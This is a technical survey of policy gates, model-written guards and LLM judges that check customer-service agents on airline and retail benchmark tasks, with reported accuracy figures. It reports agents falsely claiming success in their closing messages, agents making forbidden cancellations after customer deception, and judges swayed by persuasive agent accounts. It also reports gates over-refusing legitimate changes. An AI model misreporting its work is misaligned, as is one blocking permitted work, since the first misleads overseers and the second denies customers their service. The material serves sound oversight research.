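With these four gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate on the 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. On a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, as in the running case, agents with the gates succeeded in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. Gates can raise success as well as compliance here because 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message, and a rejection gives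 the agent the signal it was missing.

Some gates were better than others. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate gates, the four above and one for basic economy tickets, by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's answer key.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Absent from the answer key | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
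| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was almost always wrong, but it was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, and nothing in its output would have revealed the problem. The figure for the read-before-write gate probably overstates its errors. If an agent tries to make a correct change without first opening the record, the gate is right to stop it, but the audit counts the block as wrong because the change is in the answer key. Some of those 20 blocks may therefore have been right.

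Success fell only when the researchers removed the cancellation gate. It rose slightly when they removed any of the others, including the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes. The rise may be noise, but a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. On one task the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

In retail, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. Adding gates lowered success on eight tasks from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop could be chance, though a coding error also blocked some corrected retries. If a company can build a rule into the tool, it doesn't need a separate gate for that rule.

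### From policy text to code

Writing gates by hand is slow when the policy is long or changes often, so several groups have had models write them. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, which does this in two stages.

In the first stage, a model reads the policy and lists the rules that govern each tool, quoting the text for each. It looks again for rules it missed, splits compound rules, merges duplicates and sets aside any that can't be checked with the available information. Then it writes examples of requests that follow and break each rule. In the second stage, a model turns these examples into tests and writes a function for each rule, revising it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A person can correct the list of rules, the examples and the finished code.

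The best model found 77% of the relevant passages in the airline policy. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included passages, fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers appended unrelated rules from another company. The researchers also wrote 61 tests for the finished guards. The best guards passed 82% of these tests on average when people had prepared the list of rules, and 75% when a model had done everything.

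On 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something forbidden, ToolGuard's automatic guards raised the single-attempt success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. The share of tasks the agent got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Because these tasks reward blocking, they are a weak test of how often the guards stop legitimate work. When Kang and colleagues later tried ToolGuard on all 50 tasks, two of three agents became less reliable.

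ToolGuard's tests come from a model's reading of the policy, so if the model misreads a clause, the examples, tests and code can all repeat the mistake. Rabinovich and colleagues give an illustrative guard for the 24-hour rule that passes a booking only if its age is "< 24" hours, so it rejects one made exactly 24 hours ago. A model that writes such a line is deciding how the rule treats that case, which the policy's owner should decide.

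#### NOMOS, pass by pass

NOMOS, from Yu and colleagues, restricts what the model may write. People first prepare a fixed vocabulary of 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", with working code for each. They also list which tools can make a condition true and which arguments it reads. The compiler then makes four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A model matches each clause to a condition and the tools it should restrict. It does this five times, and only rules that win a majority survive.
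3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that could never work.
4. **Materialize.** The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a record of every repair and rejection.

The third pass found defects in 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
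| It demands confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool, and nothing narrows it | 11 | 2 |
| **All defects** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

The first defect is the most damaging. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up a customer by email or by name and postcode. The agent authenticates customers through those lookups, so no conversation could have got past the first step. To repair such a rule, the compiler takes *T*, the set of tools the rule restricts, and removes the members of *E*, the set of tools that can satisfy the rule's condition, leaving *T* \ *E*.

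Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after repairs, merging and voting. In a separate run without the third pass and the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model would still have needed these steps. A frontier model's version of the airline rules required authentication before the use of any of the 14 tools, although the airline has no tool for authenticating anyone.

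Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. On the stricter reading of the confirmation clause, the gate cut the retail violation rate from 30.8% to 6.9%, a smaller improvement than the airline's drop from 66.3% to 2.6%. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 because the gate refused 226 attempts. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which suggests that the drop in violations didn't come merely from doing less. In retail, the number of changes and the success rate stayed about the same.

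The compiler had produced no rule for two retail clauses, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself, and violations of these clauses made up 21 of the 40 that remained in retail. The model had proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in retail. Because a missing rule produces no errors or refusals, finding one requires going through the policy and marking which clauses have a check.

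### Facts missing from the log

A check can also have the right rule and lack the fact it needs. What happens then depends on how the engineer phrased the rule. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of their patterns denies a protected action when there is no approval on record:

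```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The line means "deny action *a* if it is a protected call and has no approval". If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. If no rule applies, the company's default applies.

Datalog treats anything absent from the records as false. Here are two rules for the airline in the same style:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), Flown(r).
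Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not ConfirmedUnflown(r).
```

Both rules are meant to stop the agent from cancelling a trip that the customer has partly flown. If the flight status is missing, the first rule finds no flown flight and allows the cancellation, while the second blocks it. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for confirmation and authorization clauses. This form can inconvenience a customer when the log is incomplete, but somebody will notice the refusal, whereas a wrongly permitted cancellation leaves no sign.

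The same choice arises when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed if a gate's own code fails, so that bugs in the gate don't block customers. For cancellations, returning REFER seems safer.

Palumbo and colleagues also record which earlier events may have influenced each action, and their rules can trace these links through any number of steps. This helps with provenance when a value doesn't appear word for word in an earlier event, such as a refund total that the agent calculated from two tool results. But the records show only possible influence. Almost everything an airline agent does follows from something the customer said, so a rule against any action influenced by an unverified claim would block nearly all of its work.

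Sometimes a fact is recorded but the check doesn't receive it. Zwerdling and colleagues designed their guards to receive the conversation, but the released version that Kang and colleagues tested doesn't pass it to them, so those guards can't test whether the customer said "yes". Checks on tool calls also can't catch an agent that wrongly refuses to act, because there is no call to examine. To catch that, an evaluation would have to search the finished trace for eligible requests that the agent didn't carry out.

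### Violations spread over several steps

An episode can break the policy even when every call in it passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen, mostly with examples from insurance.

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Purchases over $100 need approval and daily spending may not exceed $250. An agent buys three items at $90 each. | Add a check on the total |
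| Threshold laundering | Losses above $250,000 need a manager. A check passes $210,000, then a later document adds $75,000. | Repeat the check on the final figure |
| Authority creep | Three exceptions require escalation. Separate steps reclassify or merge four exceptions until one is left. | Trace the count back to the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Five facts call for a referral. Successive summaries drop four before a person reviews the file. | Decide again from the original file |

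An airline agent might open a reservation 23 hours and 50 minutes after booking, see that it qualifies for cancellation, talk to the customer for 20 minutes and then cancel. The lookup was accurate, but the booking no longer qualifies, so the cancellation check uses the time of the cancellation call. An agent might also upgrade a booking to business class and then cancel it, and both calls would pass. If the owner has ruled that an upgrade doesn't count towards eligibility, the check has to use the cabin as it was before the first change.

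Kurady and colleagues argue that better checks on single steps can't solve this, since no single step contains the evidence. They mainly recommend recomputing the quantity from the raw records and ignoring any figure passed along from earlier steps. Their examples are constructed, and they don't count how often such violations occur in practice, but the arithmetic applies to any policy that limits a total.

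Recomputing has limits too. If an earlier step deletes a suspected duplicate instead of marking it, nobody can later tell whether it was one. A customer with two accounts will have two totals. If the count depends on a judgment, such as whether an exception is "material", a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Testing a check before relying on it

Testing starts with small invented cases whose right answers are obvious from the owner's rulings. Each should test one clause, with cases on both sides of every boundary and one for each field that might be empty. A set for the cancellation check might begin like this:

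| Case | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Economy, no insurance, booked exactly 24 hours before the call | PASS |
| The same booking one minute later | FAIL |
| Business, booked ten days ago | PASS |
| Business, first flight already flown | FAIL |
| Economy with insurance, booked ten days ago | REFER |
| Economy, no insurance, booking time missing | REFER |

The last case exposes a fault in the earlier pseudocode, which has no line for a missing booking time. Such cases take little work, and model-written rules can do well on them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 airline rules in a single call, and they gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

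The engineer next runs the check on real episodes known to break the policy, including the forbidden cancellation. If the check misses one, the engineer can see whether the rule is wrong, the rule is missing or the log lacks a fact. It also helps to damage the rules on purpose, for example by deleting a condition, to see whether the tests detect the change. Of the 67 policies altered this way in *Agenra* (2026), five allowed too much, 22 blocked legitimate work and two did both. A test set containing only violations would have missed those 22.

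The third step is therefore to replay the check over past successful episodes and count the calls it would have blocked. Yu and colleagues did this for each pair of rule and tool. A telecom clause requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler had produced a rule that banned sending one while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural test, but on replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful episodes. The same condition, attached to the tool for resuming a phone line, blocked none of 44 calls, so only one of the two pairs needed repair.

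A rule that refuses none of *n* good calls could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 7% for 44 calls, and higher if many of the calls come from repeated attempts at the same task. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. And a successful episode may contain a call that broke the policy without affecting the score, so refusing a call from one isn't always a mistake. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes an airline task in which the agent was supposed to upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change its flights, but tried the flight change first. The gate correctly refused that call, even though it was in the answer key, because the ticket was still basic economy.

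Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of the refusals with the policy itself, because comparing two sets of rules won't reveal a mistake they share. The NOMOS rule against changing flights on a basic economy ticket also blocked customers who only wanted a different cabin, which the policy permits. All 15 of the rule's refusals in one reviewed sample were of this kind, and at least four of those requests had nothing else wrong with them. Yet all 228 airline refusals in a replay had counted as correct under the hand-written reference rules, because those rules contained the same mistake.

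## Putting a question to a model judge

A mechanical check returns REFER when a clause depends on something code can't read, such as a customer's reason or consent, and an engineer then has to ask a model judge about it. Code and the policy's owner have already done most of the work of judging compliance, so the judge only needs the part that is left. It is easiest to paste in the policy and the whole trace and ask whether the agent complied, but the model then has to find the facts, work out what each clause means, apply every clause and combine the results itself.

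### Special verdicts

American civil courts can ask a jury to decide only the facts of a case. A jury normally returns a *general verdict*, in which it names the winner without giving reasons. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Federal Special Verdicts*, a law review note, quotes a description of such verdicts as "inscrutable and essentially mysterious". A court can instead require a *special verdict*, a separate written finding on each issue of fact. The federal rule, in Justia's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions* (2010), lets the court submit written questions that the jury can answer briefly. The judge then applies the law to the answers, as Practical Law's *Trade Secret Litigation Strategic Use of Verdict Forms* (2024) explains.

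Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a refund. The jury might decide whether she asked to cancel before departure and whether an employee promised her the refund. It would not have to decide whether such a promise binds the airline.

Separate answers also make a compliance verdict easier to correct. If a judge returns only "non-compliant", a reviewer has to reread the trace to find out why. With an answer to each question, she may see at once that the judge attributed the agent's words to the customer, and she can correct that answer and have code recompute the verdict. Code can also recombine old answers when the owner changes a ruling, such as how many changes one "yes" covers, as long as the answers recorded what people said.

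In a hybrid form, the jury both answers the questions and names the winner. According to *Rule 49*, an online guide, the court may enter judgment based on the answers, send the jury back, or order a new trial if the answers agree with each other but not with the overall verdict. If the answers also contradict each other, the court can't enter judgment. An engineer could likewise ask a model for both the answers and an overall verdict, and send any mismatch to a person.

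The comparison with special verdicts is limited because they cover only issues of fact. To decide whether an anxious customer's storm forecast counts as a weather reason, the model judge has to apply the clause as well as report what the customer wrote, which amounts to giving a general verdict on a single clause.

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) already question judges in roughly this way on τ²-bench. They turn each task's goals into short notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and ask a model about one note at a time, repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Some of the notes are about which tools the agent called, and code could check those without a model.

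### What goes into the question

A good question to a judge has six parts:

1. one clause, with the owner's ruling on what it means;
2. the facts that code has established, marked as established so that the judge doesn't reopen them;
3. the relevant part of the trace, uncut, since a cut can remove the line that decides the matter;
4. a request for the words the judge relies on, before its answer;
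5. permission to answer that the record does not show;
6. a fixed output format that code can read.

Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each item to be graded. One reason is *rubric interference*, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the verdict on one item changing depending on the other items in the same request. For example, a judge that has just found the agent rude might be stricter about whether the agent obtained consent.

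The evidence that separate questions are more accurate is weak, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that one judge was 0.5 percentage points less accurate when asked everything at once, but this difference, based on 3,434 verdicts, could be chance. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges in several languages. When judges had to give reasons, they scored 3.0 points lower with separate questions than with joint ones, on a measure that weights each possible verdict equally. Without reasons, the difference was 0.2 points.

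These comparisons test how to group the questions, not the main advantage of separate questions here, which is that each can come with its own ruling, facts and excerpt. Still, an engineer who splits a question should do so to get answers that people can check, and shouldn't assume that accuracy will rise.

*PRIMEAPE* also weakens the case for asking for evidence first, because asking for reasons lowered scores by 1.5 points when the questions were separate. A quotation is more useful than a general explanation, since code can confirm that the words appear in the trace and that the customer wrote them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) argues that even an accurate verdict is of little use to readers who can't trace it to the evidence. But it also reports that a rule that overrode the judge lost seven correct verdicts in ten interventions. If a quotation fails the check, code should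 therefore leave the verdict open and either repeat the question or refer it to a person.

Letting the judge answer that the record does not show something, or "Unknown" in Anthropic's version, makes it less likely to invent an answer, but this may not be enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which large models tended to give wrong answers when they had too little information to answer. Small models sometimes declined to answer even when they had enough, and models' stated confidence was not a reliable guide. Where possible, code should check that the excerpt contains the necessary messages before sending the judge a question.

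The instructions also have to specify how to interpret a missing event. If the log is complete and contains no agreement from the customer, the right answer is that she didn't agree. The answer "The record does not show" is for gaps, such as a lost message or a phone call that nobody recorded.

The wording of a question can also change the judge's answer. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models answered inconsistently about the same fact depending on whether the question named the right answer or a wrong one. "Did the customer agree, decline or do neither?" is therefore safer than "The customer agreed, didn't she?" In a small test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that even two prompts with the same meaning sometimes produced different majority verdicts. Once an engineer has tested a wording, she should keep it and treat any reworded version as a new judge.

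A judge can also miss a violation it has been shown if the question is about something else. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct episodes from a simulated refund desk and inserted one fault into each copy. In 200 copies, the fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small open model flagged all 200 when it saw every step and was told to check each one, with no false alarms on 100 correct episodes. When it saw the same steps but was asked only about the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or skipped the eligibility check. But it flagged only 32 of 50 lookups with an invented product code and 6 of 50 calls to the wrong tool.

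### PolicyGuard with parts removed

PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' gate, gives some idea of which parts of a question matter. Before each state-changing call, its judge reads the conversation, the airline policy and a checklist for that tool. The booking checklist includes whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer confirmed after seeing a full summary. The judge marks each item as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

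The researchers also ran versions without the checklist, the policy or the conversation. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the judge. The figures are the share of airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.

| What the judge reads | 24 tasks to refuse | 26 tasks to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| Policy and conversation | 91.7% | 7.7% |
| Policy, checklist and conversation | 100% | 19.2% |
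| Checklist and conversation | 100% | 15.4% |
| Policy and tool calls only | 95.8% | 0% |

The last row shows the earlier test in which Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue. That version scores higher on refusals than the one that also reads the dialogue, but it does so by blocking legitimate changes too.

Adding the checklist to the policy helped with both kinds of task. On a single attempt, the agent carried out 44.2% of the legitimate changes when the judge had both, compared with 26.0% when it had only the policy. With only the checklist, the judge blocked 60.1% of calls, up from 44.1% with both, and the agent carried out 28.8% of the legitimate changes. Removing the policy may not explain all of this difference, because the checklist-only judge also had to block a call if any item was unmet, while the judge with both could treat the checklist as a guide.

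The strict rule was also harsh because the checklist had mistakes. A model had written it, and Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy. They found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and left out one, the ban on changing cabin after a customer has flown part of the trip. Five of its 48 items required something that the policy doesn't, such as telling the customer when a refund would arrive. A checklist restates the policy, so the owner needs to review it like any other ruling.

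Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with the checklist than with the policy alone, but on 50 tasks those differences could be chance. Having a separate judge seems to help too. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, the share of all tasks it got right every time was 50%, compared with 58% when a separate copy judged the calls and 46% with no review.

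Each check costs about 0.9 cents with GPT 5.4, 1.2 cents with Sonnet and 0.4 cents with Gemini, including the extra conversation after a refusal. The wait may bother customers more. The median check that let a call through took 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11.3 with Sonnet and 19.2 with Gemini. A smaller judge, GPT 5.4-mini, cut this to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks that the GPT 5.4 agent always got right fell from 58% to 52%.

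PolicyGuard is only an indirect test of the six-part question because its judge still evaluates the whole call, including things code could check, such as the five-passenger limit.

### ToolGuardian and established facts

*ToolGuardian* comes closer to giving the judge established facts. It decides whether an agent may use an external tool for a given task. Software first examines the tool's description, behaviour and source code and reduces them to short facts in a fixed vocabulary, for example that the tool can read a database. A model then receives those facts, along with what the task permits, explicit rules and a fixed answer format.

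The researchers tried this on 20 scenarios with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In some, each step was acceptable but the sequence wasn't, as when an agent reads private database records and then updates a project on an outside website. The model got all 20 right. It got 15 right when the researchers removed the explicit rules, the table of risky combinations and the fixed list of reasons, but left the facts.

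In four of those five mistakes, the model blocked a permissible scenario. The published scores imply that only six scenarios were permissible, so the model blocked four of the six. A program that blocked everything would have got 14 right. Giving the model facts without a settled rule therefore helped very little here.

The model's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers designed the scenarios and rules together. Two versions written in ordinary code also got all 20 scenarios right, while the model used about 2,700 input tokens per decision. When the facts and the rule are complete enough that a model needs no judgment, code can usually make the decision too. A model is worth using when something needs interpretation, such as a customer's reply.

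### The agent's account as testimony

An agent's messages are reliable evidence of what it said, but not of what it did. If the clause forbids subjective comments, the message containing the comment is itself the violation. If the agent writes that it has refunded $200, the judge needs a tool result to confirm it, because the claim comes from the party under review. The same goes for any reasoning the agent wrote down before acting.

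False claims of success are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench episodes from eight model families. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures. These figures probably overstate false claims, because they combine the benchmark's score with the wording of the closing message. The running case could count as a false claim, even though the agent would be truthful in saying it had cancelled the reservation.

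Judges tend to believe such messages. Advani measured how well five models could tell these failures from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640, but telling it to verify five criteria made no difference. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that judges pass more of an agent's work when the agent describes it persuasively.

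PolicyGuard's judge had instructions to trust only values confirmed by tool results, not the customer's claims, but it still accepted unconfirmed claims from the agent. In one episode, the agent said that a gift card had $200 on it, enough to cover a $192 fare difference, and the judge approved the payment. The booking system rejected it because the balance was too low. In another, the judge accepted the agent's false claim that a flight existed on the date the customer wanted. Both errors were harmless only because the tools refused the calls.

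It makes sense to leave out the closing message when the question is about something earlier. But the airline also needs to know whether that message is true, and a judge checking the procedure may not check this. In Mohammadi's experiment, one reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record contained no such subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the episode. It caught one of four invented promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 episodes.

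Asking three times and taking the majority didn't help, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time. A better remedy is to ask the model separately to list every action the agent says it has completed. Code can then look for a successful tool result for each action.

### "Did the user confirm the cancellation?"

In an invented version of the running case, the customer asks the agent to cancel her reservation and says the airline has already approved it. The agent asks whether she got the approval by phone, and she replies, "Yes, yesterday afternoon." The agent cancels the reservation and writes, "As you confirmed, I've cancelled your booking."

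Suppose an engineer gives a judge the whole trace and asks, "Did the user confirm the cancellation?" That invites an answer like this:

```
Yes. The customer requested the cancellation and answered "Yes" before
the agent went ahead. The agent also acknowledged her confirmation.
```

Each sentence sounds reasonable, but the customer's "yes" was about a phone call. The question doesn't specify whether asking for a cancellation counts as confirming it, so the judge decided that itself. It also used the agent's closing message as evidence for the point in dispute.

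A better question would look like this:

```
CLAUSE       Before cancelling, the agent must list the details of the
             cancellation and obtain the customer's agreement.
READING      Agreement covers only what the agent listed in its message
             just before. Any clear agreement counts, with or without
             the word "yes". A request to cancel is not agreement.
ESTABLISHED  The agent cancelled reservation K7QX2M after message 3.
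             The log of messages 1 to 3 is complete.
EXCERPT      [messages 1 to 3, uncut]
FIND         a. the agent's last message listing the details
             b. the customer's reply to that message
             Give the message number and exact words, or NONE.
ANSWER       AGREED, NOT AGREED or NOT SHOWN
             Use NOT SHOWN only if text that could settle the
             matter is missing.
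```

It invites a much shorter answer:

```
a. NONE
b. NONE
NOT AGREED
```

A reviewer can check this by reading three messages. The excerpt stops at the cancellation, so the agent's later claim that the customer confirmed can't influence the judge. The reading also guards against the opposite mistake of blocking a change the customer did confirm. In one of Kang and colleagues' episodes, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the judge blocked the change because this was not the literal response "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four attempts with the judge and in all four without it.

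If the agent had listed the cancellation and the customer had replied "go ahead", the judge would quote both messages and return AGREED. Code would then compare the reservation in the agent's list with the one the agent cancelled. If a message were missing from the log, the judge would return NOT SHOWN. A gate could then have the agent ask the customer again, but in an evaluation a person would have to review the episode.

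This cancellation would violate the policy even if the customer clearly agreed to it, because the booking is more than 24 hours old and no other ground applies. Code has already established that, so the judge's answer affects only the confirmation clause. A judge asked for one verdict on the whole episode might have let a polite customer's "go ahead" outweigh the eligibility rule.

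## How often model judges are right about compliance

A judge's answer may be wrong even when it is easy to check. To find out how often this happens, people have to read the same episodes and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to agreement little better than chance. Im's study is the closest to the running case and is the source of the forbidden cancellation.

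Im had two agents, built on gpt-4.1-mini and the larger gpt-4.1, attempt 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent did every task three times without a gate and three times under each of three gate designs, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators then scored all of them:

- final-state scoring;
- a gpt-4.1-mini judge;
- the same judge with the policy added to its prompt;
- the boundary evaluator, which only compares whether the task called for a state change with whether one happened.

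### Reliability and validity

The judge scored every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The first figure measures *reliability*, which is whether a method gives the same answer when repeated. *Validity* is whether the answer is about the right thing, and a method can be very reliable without being valid. For example, a program that always prints "compliant" is perfectly reliable, even though it never checks for compliance.

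The 98.2% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the judge passed about 95% of episodes. Two unrelated judges that each passed 95% at random would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Correcting for chance lowers the agreement with final-state scoring even more; Im's counts imply a kappa of about 0.07.

In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than final-state scoring. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that final-state scoring passed. A judge with such a steady bias will repeat its mistakes, so running it again won't reveal them. Im cites a large study by Norman and colleagues in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time but showed systematic biases.

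These counts can't show which evaluator was wrong, since answer keys have errors too. For that, Im needed people.

### What two people found in 120 episodes

Im chose 120 episodes to cover both domains, all the gate designs and the different patterns of disagreement, then weighted them to represent the full 2,160. Im and a colleague, a product manager at the same company, labelled each one separately. They saw the policy and the whole conversation, but not the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They answered three questions:

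- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- **Policy:** did it avoid breaking the policy?
- **Commitment:** was it right to change the data, or to leave them alone?

The answers can differ within one episode. Under Im's guidelines, an agent that gets the customer's confirmation and then changes the wrong item has followed the policy but failed on the task and the commitment. The two people disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled each disagreement in a meeting and wrote down their reasons.

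The table shows how often each evaluator's pass-or-fail judgment matched the final labels, after weighting. The last row is for a program that answers "yes" every time.

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge without the policy | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
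| "Yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Without the policy, the judge scored less than two points above a baseline that always answers "yes" on the task and the commitment. On the task, false passes made up 39.9% of all episodes and false fails 1.8%. Giving the judge the policy helped a little on the task but made no significant difference on the other two.

The design probably made the judge look somewhat worse than it is. The judge gave one overall verdict per episode, and Im compared that verdict with three separate labels. If the judge noticed a small policy violation in an otherwise successful episode, it could not report both the violation and the success.

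### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent changed data it should have left alone, as in the running case. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Because 57 of the 120 transcripts had exceeded the length limit and been cut, Im repeated the test with full transcripts to see whether the cuts were to blame. Im also added two stronger models.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
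|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 9 |

The boundary evaluator was guaranteed a perfect score on forbidden changes because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the answer key called for no change and a change happened anyway, which is what the evaluator tests for. The informative result in the table is how many of these episodes the judges let through.

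The boundary evaluator is weaker at catching other errors. People judged the commitment decision wrong in 53 episodes, including the 11 with forbidden changes. The boundary evaluator caught 24 of the 53, which were those 11 and 13 in which the agent never made a change it should have made. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change the task called for, but at the wrong time or with the wrong content. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong one of two reservations would pass this check. Sol, without the policy, caught 34 of the 53, and final-state scoring caught 40.

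With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes and 51 of the 53 wrong commitments. But it marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct on all three questions. An airline that used this judge would have to review most of its good episodes by hand.

Some of those 40 verdicts may have been defensible. The two people called an episode compliant if its final state complied, even when the agent had made and corrected mistakes. The airline policy also has rules about procedure, such as sending no message alongside a tool call, and a strict reader would fail an episode for breaking one. Such rules probably don't explain all 40 verdicts, but Im has published the judges' outputs, so other researchers can check.

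Eleven episodes is also a very small sample. Sol's six passes are consistent with a true pass rate from about 23% to 83%, and a judge that catches 11 out of 11 could still miss up to a quarter of such cases in the long run. One of the two people who labelled the episodes had designed the study. All the judges shared one basic prompt and came from OpenAI, which has since released stronger models, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. The result for Sol is still a useful warning, because the policy document moved a capable judge from passing too much to failing too much.

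### No better than "compliant" every time

On the policy question, none of the four evaluators did better than a program that always answers "compliant", which matched the labels 68.8% of the time. Sol did worse, at 59.9% without the policy and 46.0% with it. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so they don't support a ranking. That program is useless to an airline because it never finds a violation. If a judge can't beat it, the judge's overall agreement rate is no evidence that the judge can recognize compliance.

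People found this question hard too. Even after the two annotators met and agreed on a clearer criterion, their kappa on policy was only 0.306, compared with 0.686 on the task and 0.477 on the commitment. Im also calculated Gwet's AC₁, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to one verdict being much more common. On that measure, their agreement on policy rose from 0.315 to 0.595 after the meeting, so the new criterion probably helped.

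Disagreement between the two people who labeled the episodes limits what any comparison with their labels can show. They agreed on 74.2% of episodes in the second round, so a judge that copied one of them exactly would have matched the other only that often. The small judge scored 67%, not far below that, but mainly by passing nearly everything. When Im kept only the 89 episodes on which both people had independently given the same policy label, the evaluators' ranking on this question changed, but the main results for the task and the commitment stayed the same.

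### A gate that lost the evidence

Im's gates also used gpt-4.1-mini, which read the policy and decided whether each state-changing call could go ahead. The mildest gate only recorded the model's objections. The second returned them to the agent for up to two revisions, then let the last draft through. The strictest blocked the call if the revisions still failed.

Without a gate, the agents made forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline episodes and 2 of 240 retail episodes. The strictest gate didn't reduce these rates significantly. The best sign that it helped came from the smaller agent on airline tasks, where Im found 11 matched pairs of attempts in which the forbidden change happened only without the gate and 4 in which it happened only with it. The gate seemed to do harm for the larger agent on retail tasks, where 17 attempts had the right kind of outcome only without it and 4 only with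 it. Neither difference was significant after Im corrected for making eight comparisons.

The traces suggest that retail came out worse because the gate read only a digest of each conversation. The digest cut each message to 800 characters, which is how the gate missed the "pending" status and blocked a valid order change. It also covered only the last 20 messages, or the last eight if it was still longer than 6,000 characters. In another episode, the customer had proved her identity early, but long tool results pushed those messages out of the digest. The gate refused her valid requests three times, twice because it found no proof of identity, and the agent gave up. The original judge saw polite conversations and passed both episodes.

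In retail, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in airline. Im traced only a few episodes and didn't repair and rerun the gate, so it's unknown how much of the overall result the cuts explain. PolicyGuard, which reads the whole conversation, did better on the airline tasks. Im also found a similar cut in the material prepared for the human annotators and fixed it before they began.

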